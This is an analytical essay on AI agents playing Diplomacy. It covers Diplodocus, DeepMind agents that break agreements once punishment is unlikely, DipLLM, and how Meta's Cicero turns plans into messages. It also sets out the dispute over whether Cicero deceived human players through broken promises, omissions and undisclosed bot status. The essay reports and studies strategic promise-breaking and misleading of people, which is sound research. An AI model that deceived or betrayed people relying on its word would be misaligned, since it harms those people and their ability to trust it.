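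Diplodocus surprised Zijlstra again in a game where he played Austria and it played Italy. Early on, it moved into one of his home centres, which looked like an act of war. It then built two fleets, which would be of limited use against a largely inland power, and repeatedly ordered its units to support his when his didn't need support. Zijlstra took this as an offer to work together and accepted. He left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

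This was a betrayal, but it is much harder to say whether Diplodocus planned it from the start. Its search covers one turn at a time and has no step for planning to reassure Austria now and attack later. However, it may have learned in self-play that positions with a trusting neighbour tend to turn out well, in which case it would reassure Austria without explicitly planning to exploit that trust. Or cooperating with Austria may have been its best option until Zijlstra lowered his guard, when attacking became better. The expert's remark about reconsidering alliances every turn fits this second explanation. Either way, Diplodocus attacked because of a calculation about the score, though its earlier friendliness may have come partly from human custom.

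Zijlstra now copies some of this play. When he is under attack, he heads for Scandinavia or Iberia, which are easier to defend, and worries less about his home centres. He still won't play the full German opening because it depends entirely on one alliance, and he says people learn to avoid such gambles as they gain experience. Diplodocus is therefore unlikely to have learned the opening from expert games, though it may have found a rough version in games by less experienced players.

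### Agreements that agents can break

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind gave no-press agents a way to make promises, which they had lacked. They took agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained, first on human games and then by reinforcement learning, and tried two kinds of agreement that pairs of agents could make about their orders for the next turn.

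The simpler kind was a peace agreement, in which each side agreed not to move into a province the other occupied, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. Two agents were at peace for the turn if both proposed it. To decide whether to propose peace, an agent simulated the next turn several times with the agreement and several times without it, then compared its estimated chances of winning.

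The second kind specified every order for both sides. Each agent could propose one such joint plan to each of the other six, then had to choose a single plan from all those it had made or received. An agreement came into force only if both partners chose the same one. A lopsided proposal was therefore likely to fail, because the other side could get a better offer elsewhere. The agents scored plans with a rule from game theory called the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the plan with the largest product of the two sides' gains,

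$$(d_1 - d_1^0)(d_2 - d_2^0)$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two sides' chances of winning under the plan, and $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ are their chances without a deal. Suppose one plan adds six percentage points to France's chances and one to England's, and another adds three to each. The products are 6 and 9, so the rule picks the second plan even though the first has the larger total gain. The agents also updated their no-deal estimates to reflect the deals that each side could expect to make with others.

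At first the researchers made agreements binding, and agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as otherwise identical agents that couldn't. Peace agreements gave a smaller advantage, of up to 56%. The benefit to each negotiator grew with the number of other negotiators in the game.

The researchers then allowed agents to break agreements. The simplest agents of this kind made deals as before but chose their orders as if they had agreed to nothing, and even they beat the agents that kept their agreements. A more calculating kind assumed that its partner would comply, compared its best orders within the agreement with its best orders overall, and broke the agreement whenever doing so looked better. It won two to three times as often as the agents that always complied. Under the detailed agreements, breaking a deal is an advantage because a partner who commits to a full set of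 orders has revealed exactly which centres it will leave unguarded.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents refused to make further deals with any agent that had broken one with them. This greatly reduced the breakers' advantage and in some line-ups removed it. Other agents punished the breaker for the rest of the game. Instead of maximising their own chance of winning, $V_i$, they maximised $V_i - V_j$, where $V_j$ is the breaker's chance. Suppose one set of orders would give the betrayed agent a 20% chance and the breaker 30%, while another would give them 17% and 15%. An agent maximising only its own chance would pick the first. The punishing agent picks the second, because a difference of +2 points is better than −10, even though this lowers its own chance by three points. When punishing agents outnumbered the breakers, the breakers won less often than the punishing agents.

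These breakers broke agreements for tiny gains and made enemies early, so the researchers built one that waited for a better opportunity. It kept every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one exceeded a threshold and its partners' ability to retaliate fell below another. After that it behaved like the calculating breaker. The researchers tested many pairs of thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games against six punishing agents, and kept the pair that won most often.

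| | Peace agreements | Detailed agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Breaker's win rate in those games | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Overall advantage over the punishing agents | 1.7% more wins | 1.0% more wins |

The adapted breaker became honest nearly all the time without any reward for honesty. This fits the earlier formula for when betrayal is advantageous. Punishment raises the later loss, so the agent waits for an unusually large gain and a victim too weak to do much damage. Kramár and colleagues note that people often do the same, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. They suggest that the structure of Diplomacy makes this strategy effective for both humans and AI agents.

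That is a good argument, but their experiment supports only part of it. The researchers gave the agent the option of breaking a promise, along with the two considerations that should govern it, so the agent did not discover that option for itself. The search only set the thresholds. The agent won 53% of the games in which it broke a promise, but that doesn't mean the breaks caused the wins, since an agent with weak opponents and a large immediate gain available was probably well placed already. The underlying network had also first been trained to imitate people. The experiment does show that the best timing came from the incentives, because the researchers chose the thresholds purely by how often the agent won.

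Punishing agents lose centres and win fewer games when they punish, so if they were free to learn, they might stop punishing, or start breaking agreements themselves. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishing agents was almost, but not completely, stable. They suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents, or keeping track of reputations between games, might help.

Their protocols also leave out much of what makes promises difficult in the full game. Each agreement covers one turn and two players, and it is always clear whether someone has broken it. An agent can't make a vague promise, lie about what a third player intends, apologise, or persuade others to help punish a player who breaks an agreement, so only the injured agent responds. Because the agents can't lie about facts, the results concern broken promises and show little about deception more generally.

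### A language model trained on a planner's choices

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play no-press Diplomacy. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and used DipNet to generate games for it to learn from. A piKL search, with DipNet as the anchor policy, estimated the value of the candidate orders in these games. They then trained the model to reproduce the orders, giving more weight to those with higher estimated values. Like DipNet, the model chooses orders one unit at a time.

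Training mattered much more than the model's existing knowledge. Playing alone against six copies of DipNet, Llama scored 9.9% before training and 29.4% afterwards. When it had to write all its orders at once, it scored less than 1%, with or without training. In a mixed pool of agents, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero averaged 20.8% when neither searched during play. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM used 1.5% as much training data as Cicero.

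DipLLM falls between the two accounts because it imitates the output of a planner. It doesn't compare possible orders before choosing, so if the scoring rule changed, it would presumably play the same way until someone retrained it. A good record in ordinary games therefore can't show whether a language model is calculating its moves or has learned to reproduce the results of another program's calculations.

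Xu and colleagues describe one of DipLLM's games as an example of deception. Playing England, it tied down French units with its armies in Burgundy and Picardy while its fleets attacked the poorly defended Mid-Atlantic. It then took Spain and eventually all of France's territory. But England and France had been in a standoff, so France had no reason to expect cooperation, and the move was a good feint against an enemy rather than a betrayal. The paper doesn't measure how often DipLLM helps other powers or turns on them.

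### Whether separately trained agents learn to cooperate with each other

If allies help almost anyone who wants to win, agents with very different training should all learn to cooperate. The agents in these studies did so in a loose sense. They regularly supported other powers' units, and those that could make agreements won more often than those that couldn't. This is weak evidence for convergence, because most of the agents, though not DORA, were first trained on human games.

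In the DORA study, Bakhtin and colleagues repeated the training from a different random starting point. One DORA playing against six copies from the other run scored 7.5%, and 3.2% when the runs were swapped, both well below the average of 14.3%. Lack of skill can't easily explain these scores, because both runs used the same method and should have produced about equally strong agents. Each group had probably developed its own customs about who supports whom, which the outsider didn't know. An agent that started from human play and improved through self-play scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, which were also built from human data, but only 3.2% against six DORAs.

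Agents that learn to cooperate out of self-interest may not all learn to cooperate in the same way. An agent trained among copies of itself may find those copies the easiest allies because their orders fit together, even if it has no particular loyalty to them. Six copies of DORA held a lone SearchBot to 1.1% of the score, although they could not exchange messages.

None of these studies both trained agents from scratch and gave them a way to make agreements. Such agents would have no human examples of keeping or breaking a promise, and at first a proposal would mean nothing to them. If they learned to rely on agreements, and then to break them late in the game when the victim was weak, the case for planning would be much stronger than it is now.

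## How Cicero turns a plan into messages

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, had to negotiate in English as well as give orders. It has two main parts. A planner, closely related to the one in Diplodocus, chooses the orders, and a language model writes the messages. Before each message, the planner settles on one set of orders for Cicero and another for the player who will receive the message. The language model is given these orders, called intents, and writes what a person with them in mind might have written.

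*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* includes a negotiation that illustrates the whole process. Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England that both would do better to end. England has a fleet in the Channel. France has a fleet within reach of Edinburgh and armies on the coast in Kiel and Holland. Cicero has just suggested a truce that would let England concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers supplied three different replies from England and recorded what Cicero planned after each.

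### Predicting everyone's orders

Cicero first uses a model trained on human games to predict the orders of all seven players from the board, the recent orders and the messages it has sent and received. This is the anchor policy, as in Diplodocus, except that it also uses the messages. If England has just agreed to leave the Channel, the model assigns that move a higher probability, because people who agree to something usually do it.

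The planner compares 35 possible sets of orders for each player. It first draws 30 from the anchor policy. To find good moves that people tend to miss, it also generates up to 1,024 more with a faster network, which learned through self-play and doesn't use messages, and adds the 30 with the highest probability under that network. It then keeps the 35 that are most likely under the anchor policy.

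An agent that only followed the anchor policy would be easy to fool. In an example from the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the model gave a 94% probability to England convoying an army to Norway, the natural next step after its opening. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave Belgium 85%. In human games, players seldom send such thanks without an agreement, so the model had learned to associate the thanks with the move without learning that the agreement causes both. Meta AI's 2022 announcement, *CICERO*, describes the same weakness with an example in which a player gets the agent to leave Paris by saying they are glad it agreed to go.

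### Choosing Cicero's own orders

Cicero avoids this mistake by planning. It uses piKL, the method that balances expected score against closeness to human play, modified to allow for private conversations. If Cicero is playing Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria, France doesn't know about it and can't react. The planner therefore pairs Cicero with each of the other six players and runs a separate calculation of 256 rounds for each pair. The faster network fills in the orders of the remaining five players. Like Diplodocus, the planner draws $\lambda$ at random when predicting what each player will do.

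The other players also make agreements that are hidden from Cicero. For example, Germany may have promised to support France into either Ruhr or Munich. Whichever it was, the French and German orders are likely to match. The planner draws 1,000 combinations of the other players' predicted orders and gives more weight to those that fit together, because players who can talk tend to coordinate their orders.

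It then chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a)$$

where $Q(a)$ is Cicero's expected score, $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would take that action after the same conversation, and $\lambda$ is 0.003. The second term gives Cicero a small incentive to act as its messages would lead people to expect. Suppose that after agreeing to the truce, a person would withdraw the fleet 90% of the time and attack Edinburgh 1% of the time. The second term then favours withdrawing by

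$$0.003 \times \ln\frac{0.90}{0.01} \approx 0.0135$$

so Cicero will attack only if it expects this to raise its score by more than 1.35 percentage points. That is a low price for breaking an agreement, given that the average score is 14.3%. It is also not an estimate of how much trust Cicero would lose. It reflects only how unusual the attack would be for a person in that position.

The three replies from England led to three different plans.

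| England's reply | Cicero's assessment | Cicero's plan |
|---|---|---|
| It will leave the Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic | 85% chance that England moves to the North Sea | Withdraw the fleet and start moving the armies away from the coast |
| It can't trust France not to stab it | About 90% chance that England attacks | Attack Edinburgh with the fleet and keep the armies on the coast |
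| It will leave the Channel if the French armies leave Kiel and Holland | Leaving both would make France too vulnerable | Withdraw the fleet but keep the armies on the coast |

In the third case, England was trying to take advantage of Cicero. Cicero has no component for judging whether another player's message is a lie. It predicts England's moves from what people usually do after such a conversation and from what would benefit England, then looks for its own best response. Here it took the safe part of the deal.

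The expected scores come from another network, which learned through self-play that stayed close to human play. The self-play games had no messages because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. In simulated games against six agents that imitated people, Cicero's average score was 32.0%. It fell to 25.8% when the researchers replaced the network with one trained only on human games.

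### Deciding what to ask for

Once Cicero's half of the intent is set, the planner chooses orders for the recipient. It considers only orders that are at least a tenth as probable as the most likely ones, both in its own prediction and in a model of what people would discuss at that point. From these it picks the orders with the highest expected score for Cicero. In the truce, England's move to the North Sea should qualify easily. France might do even better if England left London undefended, but Cicero won't suggest that if England would almost never do it.

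England's interests therefore matter only indirectly. The planner predicts that players will favour orders that benefit them, so those orders are more likely to qualify, but Cicero chooses among the qualifying orders based on its own score. This should often lead to offers that help both sides, because people are unlikely to accept offers that don't.

The intent also includes orders for the next movement turn. To save time, Cicero gets these from a model trained on human games instead of from the planner. The model fills in both players' orders, taking the current turn's planned orders as given.

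### Teaching a language model to write from a plan

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers started with a model already trained on internet text and trained it further on games from webDiplomacy. Of the 125,261 games they had, 40,408 included messages, and these contained about 12.9 million messages, or roughly 320 per game. The model learned to predict each message from the earlier conversation, the board, recent orders and the sender's rating, among other things. When Cicero played, the researchers set the rating to the highest of five bands so that the model would imitate better players.

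A model trained only in this way would write what people usually write, whatever Cicero was planning. To make it follow a plan, the researchers had to attach an intent to every message in the training data. They defined a message's intent as the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give if neither wrote anything more. The orders that players eventually gave did not reliably show this intent.

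The researchers therefore trained a separate model to infer the intended orders from the conversation. They gave it only the messages up to the one it was labelling, so later changes of mind couldn't affect the label. They also added an artificial message from each player saying that they had entered their orders, which led the model to treat the orders as agreed.

To deal with lies, they trained this model only on turns that seemed truthful. They gave each turn a lie score,

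$$L = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$$

where $M$ is a list of accusations such as "you lied to me last turn". $P_{i \to j}$ is the probability, according to a language model, that player $i$ would send such a message to player $j$ at the start of the next turn, given the new position $s_{t+1}$ and the previous turn's conversation $D_t$. A turn scores highly if someone would probably complain afterwards. The researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. This is a clever way to find lies without anyone having to label them, but it will miss those that the victim would have had no reason to notice.

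The researchers tested the labels on 194 messages they had matched with orders by hand. The simplest version of the method included the right orders 77% of the time. This rose to 87% when they started from a model that had already learned to write Diplomacy messages, to 93% with the artificial agreement, and to 97% after they removed the suspected lies. The last step improved the labels for only about eight messages, so the test is too small to measure its benefit precisely.

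The labels explain much of Cicero's honesty. Suppose that in an old game England promised to support France in Belgium and then attacked Brest. If the researchers had used England's actual orders as the label, the language model would have learned that players who plan to attack Brest offer support in Belgium, and it might have made the same false offer when Cicero planned such an attack. England's lie is still in the training data, but the label inferred from the conversation pairs it with a plan to give support, so the model learns to make the offer when that is the plan.

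The researchers showed the effect of intents by giving the model three plans for England in the same position. The model asked France for support when the plan was to take Belgium with French help, and offered support when the plan was to help France take Belgium.

Two expert players who worked on the project then rated messages for 126 situations they had chosen as interesting. They didn't know which version of the model had written each message. The table shows the share of messages that met each standard before any filtering.

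| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Adding the board state to the model's input did the most to prevent messages that made no sense in the position. Adding the intent raised the number of messages that fitted the plan from 105 to 117 out of 126. Even the model given only the conversation wrote messages that fitted the plan three-quarters of the time, presumably because many messages, such as a greeting or a question about Belgium, are compatible with almost any plan. The rating is therefore a better measure of how rarely Cicero contradicted its plans than of how fully it revealed them.

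### Rejecting bad messages

Cicero generates several candidate messages and filters them before sending one. The researchers trained 16 classifiers to tell real messages from damaged ones, such as a message with Paris replaced by Picardy. If any classifier gives a message a high enough probability of being nonsense, Cicero rejects it. In its games against people, this filter removed 53% of the candidates. Simpler rules blocked insults, exact repetitions and phrases such as "previous game", since Cicero had no previous game to discuss.

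A second filter screens for messages that contradict Cicero's plan. It estimates how likely Cicero's intended orders would seem to someone reading the conversation with and without the message, and rejects the message if it lowers that probability too much. In the truce, Cicero intends to withdraw its fleet to the North Atlantic. A message saying the fleet will stay put would make the withdrawal seem less likely, so the filter should remove it. The researchers set the threshold using 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, 20 of which contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of those 20 but also rejected about a quarter of the other messages.

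Neither filter prevents Cicero from revealing too much. If Cicero plans to attack Edinburgh, a message announcing the attack is consistent with the plan but gives England a chance to defend. The third filter predicts how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages, then estimates Cicero's score if it carries out its plan against that response. If the best and worst messages differ by at least 0.7 percentage points in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero discards the worst three and chooses at random from the rest. The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time.

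In the truce, Cicero is also moving its armies away from the coast. Telling England this would be honest, but the filter would probably discard the message if it might tempt England to attack. A message that mentioned only the fleet would be more likely to pass. When experts compared accepted and rejected messages and had a preference, they chose the accepted one 62% of the time, which suggests a modest improvement.

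This filter is the closest Cicero comes to planning its words, because it compares messages by what they would lead the other player to do. It does not take into account whether a message is true. Messages are mostly honest when they reach this stage because the model writes them from Cicero's real plan and the second filter removes some of the contradictions. If a false reassurance got through by mistake, the third filter might well keep it.

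### What Cicero's honesty covered

Cicero was mostly honest because it always gave the language model the orders it currently intended to submit. Noam Brown, one of its designers, confirmed this in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, where the team posted as MetaAI_Official. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* says the team chose this design to make Cicero as honest as possible and better at coordinating with others, but acknowledges that it could also reveal Cicero's plans to an enemy.

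Andrew Goff, an expert player on the team, described it differently in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*. He said that Cicero played better when it didn't lie and that it had learned, as the best human players do, that lying is a poor strategy. Goff saw many versions of Cicero play, so the first claim may well be right, although the paper reports no experiment comparing honest and lying versions. The second is misleading, because the researchers found, or at least believed, that honesty worked and built it in. They didn't train Cicero by letting it choose whether to lie and rewarding it for winning.

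Their method applied to each message when Cicero sent it, but Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and it submitted the latest version at the end of the turn. Suppose Cicero tells England that its fleet will withdraw, then hears from Germany that Edinburgh will be undefended. If the new plan is to attack, Cicero will break its promise to England, even though the promise was truthful when Cicero made it. Goff said on Reddit that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident in this way. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, another member of the team, making the same point, that Cicero's messages match its current plans but those plans sometimes change.

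Cicero had no procedure for warning England that it had changed its mind, as an honest person might. The model that decided when to write used the conversation and the board, but not Cicero's intents, so a change of plan didn't in itself prompt a message. The researchers added a rule that made Cicero write to players it planned to help or to join in an attack, but no rule for writing to players it had decided to let down.

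The short turns in Cicero's games with people made the problem slightly worse. Players had five minutes to negotiate, and Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message. The researchers used a separate machine for its conversation with each player, and a new message from Germany didn't interrupt a message that Cicero was preparing for England. Cicero could therefore send England a message based on an outdated plan.

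Cicero could also mislead people by leaving things out. Brown said that it might withhold details from a player it had decided to attack. In one of the three English plans in the researchers' demonstration, England would take Norway and move aggressively into the Barents Sea, next to Russia. The model told Germany about both moves, but asked Russia only whether it minded an English army in Norway. It sent Russia exactly the same question under another plan that didn't include the Barents Sea, so Russia couldn't have told from the question which of the two plans England had.

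Goff told Vice that Cicero had learned by itself not to volunteer information, but usually gave an honest answer to a specific question. It may have learned some of this from human messages, since people seldom warn the player they are about to attack. But the researchers had also built a filter to keep it from volunteering information.

Promises about later turns were less reliable. Cicero based them on the orders that its imitation model had filled in for those turns, but the planner could choose different orders when the next turn came. If Cicero told Italy that it would send support next year, the message reflected what a person might plan in that position. This doesn't fit the usual definition of a lie very well, because Cicero didn't intend to do otherwise, but it had no firm intention to help either.

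The intent also contained only orders for Cicero and the recipient, so it didn't cover Cicero's reasons, its opinion of a third player or its account of what someone else had said. The nonsense filters removed some false statements on these subjects, but the researchers acknowledge that they had little control over how Cicero explained itself or revealed information. Cicero sometimes contradicted itself too. In a test game as Austria, it asked Italy to move an army to Venice, then said it didn't like the move, and Italy pointed out that the move had been Cicero's idea.

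### Which parts plan and which imitate

The planning and imitation accounts each describe some of Cicero's decisions.

| Decision | How Cicero makes it |
|---|---|
| Its orders this turn | Planning, with a small pull towards what a person would do |
| The orders it wants from the recipient | Imitation helps to narrow the options, then planning picks the best for Cicero |
| The orders it expects next turn | Imitation |
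| The wording of a message | Imitation, guided by the plan |
| Which message to send | Filters for errors, and sometimes a comparison of the likely effects |
| When to write, and to whom | Imitation, with added rules |

Betrayal is therefore mostly a result of planning. Cicero attacks a partner when its search finds that doing so is worth more than the small penalty for departing from human behaviour. Brown explained on Reddit that Cicero always tries to maximise its own score, but plays like a person when every option is worth the same, for instance when it is certain to lose. It may then retaliate against whoever attacked it, as a human player might.

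Cicero's friendliness comes largely from imitation. At the start of a game there is no conversation to continue, so the researchers added two messages by expert players to the model's input, as if Cicero had already sent them to other powers. In one, the player called the alliance between Austria and Turkey underrated and offered to help Turkey take a centre. The language model then wrote its own opening message in a similar style. People comparing 121 pairs of messages preferred the ones written with these examples 73% of the time. The planner decided which orders Cicero would discuss but did not produce the warm tone.

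### Whether Cicero represents an alliance

Cicero has no list of allies and no record of how far it trusts each player. It plans one turn at a time and chooses messages for their effect on that turn's orders. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* says that Cicero doesn't consider how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

Some information about past cooperation does carry over. The language models' input includes recent messages, though Emily Dinan, another of the designers, said on Reddit that this usually meant only a few turns' worth. If Austria and Italy agreed in 1902 not to attack each other, the text of the agreement would probably be gone from the input by 1905. The network that estimates scores takes the board and recent orders as input, but not the messages. It may have learned that a power tends to do well when a neighbour has been supporting it, and that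 attacking that neighbour leads to trouble. But it can't distinguish an attack that breaks a promise from the same attack when no promise was made.

Meta AI made a stronger claim in its announcement, saying that Cicero could work out that it would need a particular player's support later in the game and then develop a strategy to win that player over. The published design has no step that does this. Cicero did discuss long-term plans in its messages. In one test game as Austria, it discussed with Italy whether to go west or attack Turkey, recommended attacking Turkey by sea, and agreed to help the following year. The researchers describe this as building an alliance, and it must have looked like one to Italy. But the long-term advice came from a model trained on many such conversations, and the planner had not looked that far ahead.

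Cicero could still cooperate with Italy for years. On each turn, the search might predict that Italy would probably help and that helping Italy in return would lead to a better position. Friendly messages would make Italy's help more likely, and each successful turn would add more friendly messages and supportive orders to the history that the models used on the next turn. So an alliance could last without Cicero ever deciding to form one, and it could end on any turn when attacking Italy looked slightly better.

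## Cicero's games against people and the dispute over whether it deceived them

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, none of whom knew that one of their opponents was a program. It did well, but it gave some players assurances that it didn't honour. Meta and its critics disagree about whether that was deception.

### The league results

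The league played "blitz" games on webDiplomacy with five minutes of negotiation per turn, so a game took no more than two hours. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, or about 132 per game. It averaged a score of 25.8%, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. Meta's paper, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describes this as more than double the human average. The opponents' average follows from Cicero's, because the scores in a game add up to 100% and the other six players share the remainder.

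*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) lists every participant's average score in the games with Cicero. Nine people averaged higher than Cicero, but six of them played only once, and one good game is enough for a high average. Among the 46 participants who played more than one game, Cicero came fourth, which puts it in the top 10%. Among the 19 who played at least five, it came second, behind a person who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The tournament had 21 participants and ranked them by their best three games.

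Cicero's opponents varied in skill. Fourteen of the 82 people scored nothing, either because they had lost every centre or because someone else had won outright. The results show that Cicero was much better than the average blitz player and about as good as the strong ones, but not how it would do at a table of seven experts.

### What a reputation was worth in these games

Players in this league risked less by breaking a promise than in most forms of Diplomacy. The average opponent met Cicero about three times, and two people met it 11 times, but the site hid usernames during a game, so a betrayal could only lose Cicero the goodwill of its current opponents. They had at most 16 negotiated turns to punish it.

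A human player with five minutes for six conversations has 50 seconds for each. That leaves little time to warn the others after losing a centre to a supposed ally, or to check with Germany when France's story seems doubtful. Cicero was under less time pressure because it ran its six conversations on separate machines.

The scoring also rewarded greed late in the game. It used the square of each player's centre count, which rises by 9 when a player goes from four centres to five and by 21 when a player goes from ten to eleven. A leader therefore had the most to gain from taking one more centre, even from an ally, and everyone knew which turn would be the last.

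In his 2022 essay *On the Diplomacy AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that these conditions suited Cicero unusually well. He expected it to do badly at a world championship with full-length turns. Cicero's designers had built it not to mislead people on purpose. Mowshowitz pointed out that a player who knew how it worked could therefore exploit it by asking about its plans every turn, though its anonymity protected it from such questioning.

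A member of the Cicero team replied in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog that the fixed end date had, if anything, hurt Cicero, because it handled endgame tactics well and would have gained from a few more game years. Mowshowitz answered that he was less concerned with how anyone played the ending than with how knowing the end date changes earlier play. The two points are compatible, since a longer game might well have raised Cicero's score but would also have given its victims more time to retaliate.

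It isn't clear that Cicero made much use of the deadline. The network that estimates its scores takes the year and the scoring system as inputs, so it could in principle have learned that a betrayal on the last turn can't be punished later in the game. But a commenter on Mowshowitz's essay watched a game with six copies of Cicero and one person, and noticed that on the final turn the copies playing Turkey and Germany each missed a centre that a careful planner would have taken. This is one viewer's impression of one game, and the misses could also have been tactical errors.

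### What the opponents knew

webDiplomacy tells its users that the site takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI agents. It didn't tell the league's players that they were in such a game. Brown and colleagues give two reasons for this. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected that players who knew about it would treat it differently. In Meta's earlier no-press experiments, in which players knew that an agent was present, several said they had tried to identify it in order to attack it.

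No message sent during the 40 games showed that anyone believed they were playing a program. After one game, a player said in a chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion didn't spread. The team thought Cicero went undetected partly because players were under time pressure and because people make similar mistakes. After the experiment, the researchers told everyone about Cicero and asked for consent to publish their conversations.

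All 82 people falsely believed Cicero was a person before it promised them anything, and Meta's researchers were responsible for that belief. This matters to the dispute because an opponent who thinks Cicero is a person will also take its promises and excuses as a person's.

### What Meta claimed

Meta's claims about Cicero's honesty differ in strength depending on who made them and where. The strongest came from Mike Lewis, a member of the team, in a Twitter post. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of systems that mislead people, quotes part of the post. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the qualification that followed.

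| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
| The paper, on Cicero's conduct | "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" |
| The paper, on basing messages on the intended orders | "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate" |
| The paper, on Cicero's faults | It "occasionally sent messages that contained grounding errors, contradicted its plans" |
| Lewis on Twitter | Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" |
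| Lewis, in the same post | "However, sometimes it changes its mind" |
| Andrew Goff to Vice | "Performance was better even if CICERO just straight out said it was attacking" |

The paper's claim is fairly modest, since "largely" allows for exceptions and the team disclosed that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans. They gave no examples of a player losing out as a result, and they didn't measure how often Cicero was honest with its opponents. Meta AI went further on its website, where it promoted a video about Cicero's strength "through its use of honesty".

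Park and colleagues attribute both "largely honest and helpful" and "never intentionally backstab" to Cicero's developers, and press reports repeated the two phrases together as Meta's position. Only the first appears in the Cicero paper. The second is easier to refute if "backstab" has its ordinary meaning, because most people would call a surprise attack on an ally an intentional backstab. Lewis apparently meant that Cicero never offers friendship while planning an attack. By that definition, it could offer friendship sincerely and attack two minutes later without backstabbing.

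### The promise to England

Park and colleagues read transcripts of Cicero's games and reported several cases in which they thought it had deceived people. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, a definition that doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. The journal *Patterns* published their survey in May 2024.

Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero, playing France, finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Cicero and Germany discussed which of them should move into the North Sea and settled on an invasion. Cicero then told England that it would help defend the North Sea if anyone attacked. Once England was relying on this, Cicero told Germany to go ahead and added that England thought it had Cicero's support.

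Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero was already planning the attack with Germany when it made its promise to England, so it can't simply have changed its plans later. This rules out the most innocent explanation, that Cicero made an honest promise and then got a better offer, but it leaves at least three others.

Cicero may have changed its plan twice. Since every message led it to recalculate, it could have planned the invasion while talking to Germany, switched to defending England after England wrote, and then switched back. *We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that this is technically possible but rejects it as an absurd excuse. The essay compares two people who agree to share a flat. One has already signed a lease elsewhere and keeps quiet to avoid an awkward talk. The other means to move in but then gets a job in another city. We forgive the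 second person more easily, partly because we expect them to call as soon as they know, but Cicero didn't tell England that its plan had changed.

The promise may also have been an error, a message that contradicted the planned orders and got past the filter meant to catch it. One such message would be enough to produce the whole sequence. The final remark to Germany can also be explained without a scheme. The language model's input included Cicero's recent conversations with all six players, which showed that England had been counting on French support, and the remark described this correctly. On this explanation, the promise was a lie because it stated an intention Cicero didn't have, but no part of Cicero selected the message for being false.

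Cicero may instead have set out to trick England. In The Conversation article *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, Park and colleagues wrote that Cicero approached Germany with a plan to trick England into leaving itself open. This claim goes beyond the messages, in which Cicero and Germany discuss an invasion. It also doesn't fit Cicero's one-turn planner, which had no step for building a false alliance and exploiting it later.

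But the design did allow something close to a trick, because Cicero could benefit from a false belief, and even help to preserve it, without having planned to create it. Its last filter did not check whether messages were true, so it could have favoured a false reassurance over a more candid message because the reassurance would leave England exposed. The planner also predicted England's orders from the conversation, so it would have rated an attack more highly once England trusted France.

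Whichever explanation is correct, this was a betrayal, because England had reason to count on France and France encouraged Germany to attack. Whether Cicero also broke its promise depends on the orders it gave its own units, but Park and colleagues present only the messages.

### The demilitarised zone and the pact with Russia

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, which both would keep out of, and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. Here the agreement came first, so a change of mind explains it well. But England may have asked for something that Cicero couldn't sincerely offer. A demilitarised zone is useful only if it lasts for several turns, and Cicero had no firm plan beyond the current one. Its agreement to keep out would have matched its orders for that turn without being a real commitment to later ones.

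*We need to talk about Cicero* cites a commenter who doubted that such a message was a promise, and suggested that to Cicero, a promise to keep Galicia demilitarised might just be the phrase that winning players use in that position. This is partly right, because the language model did learn the phrase from people. But its training also tied the phrase to orders that stay out of Galicia, so the message carried some information about what Cicero would do next. The person who received it also had good reason to read it as a promise.

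In the third example, Cicero, playing Austria, made a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia and then attacked. Russia asked why and said that Austria was now obviously a threat to everyone. Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria.

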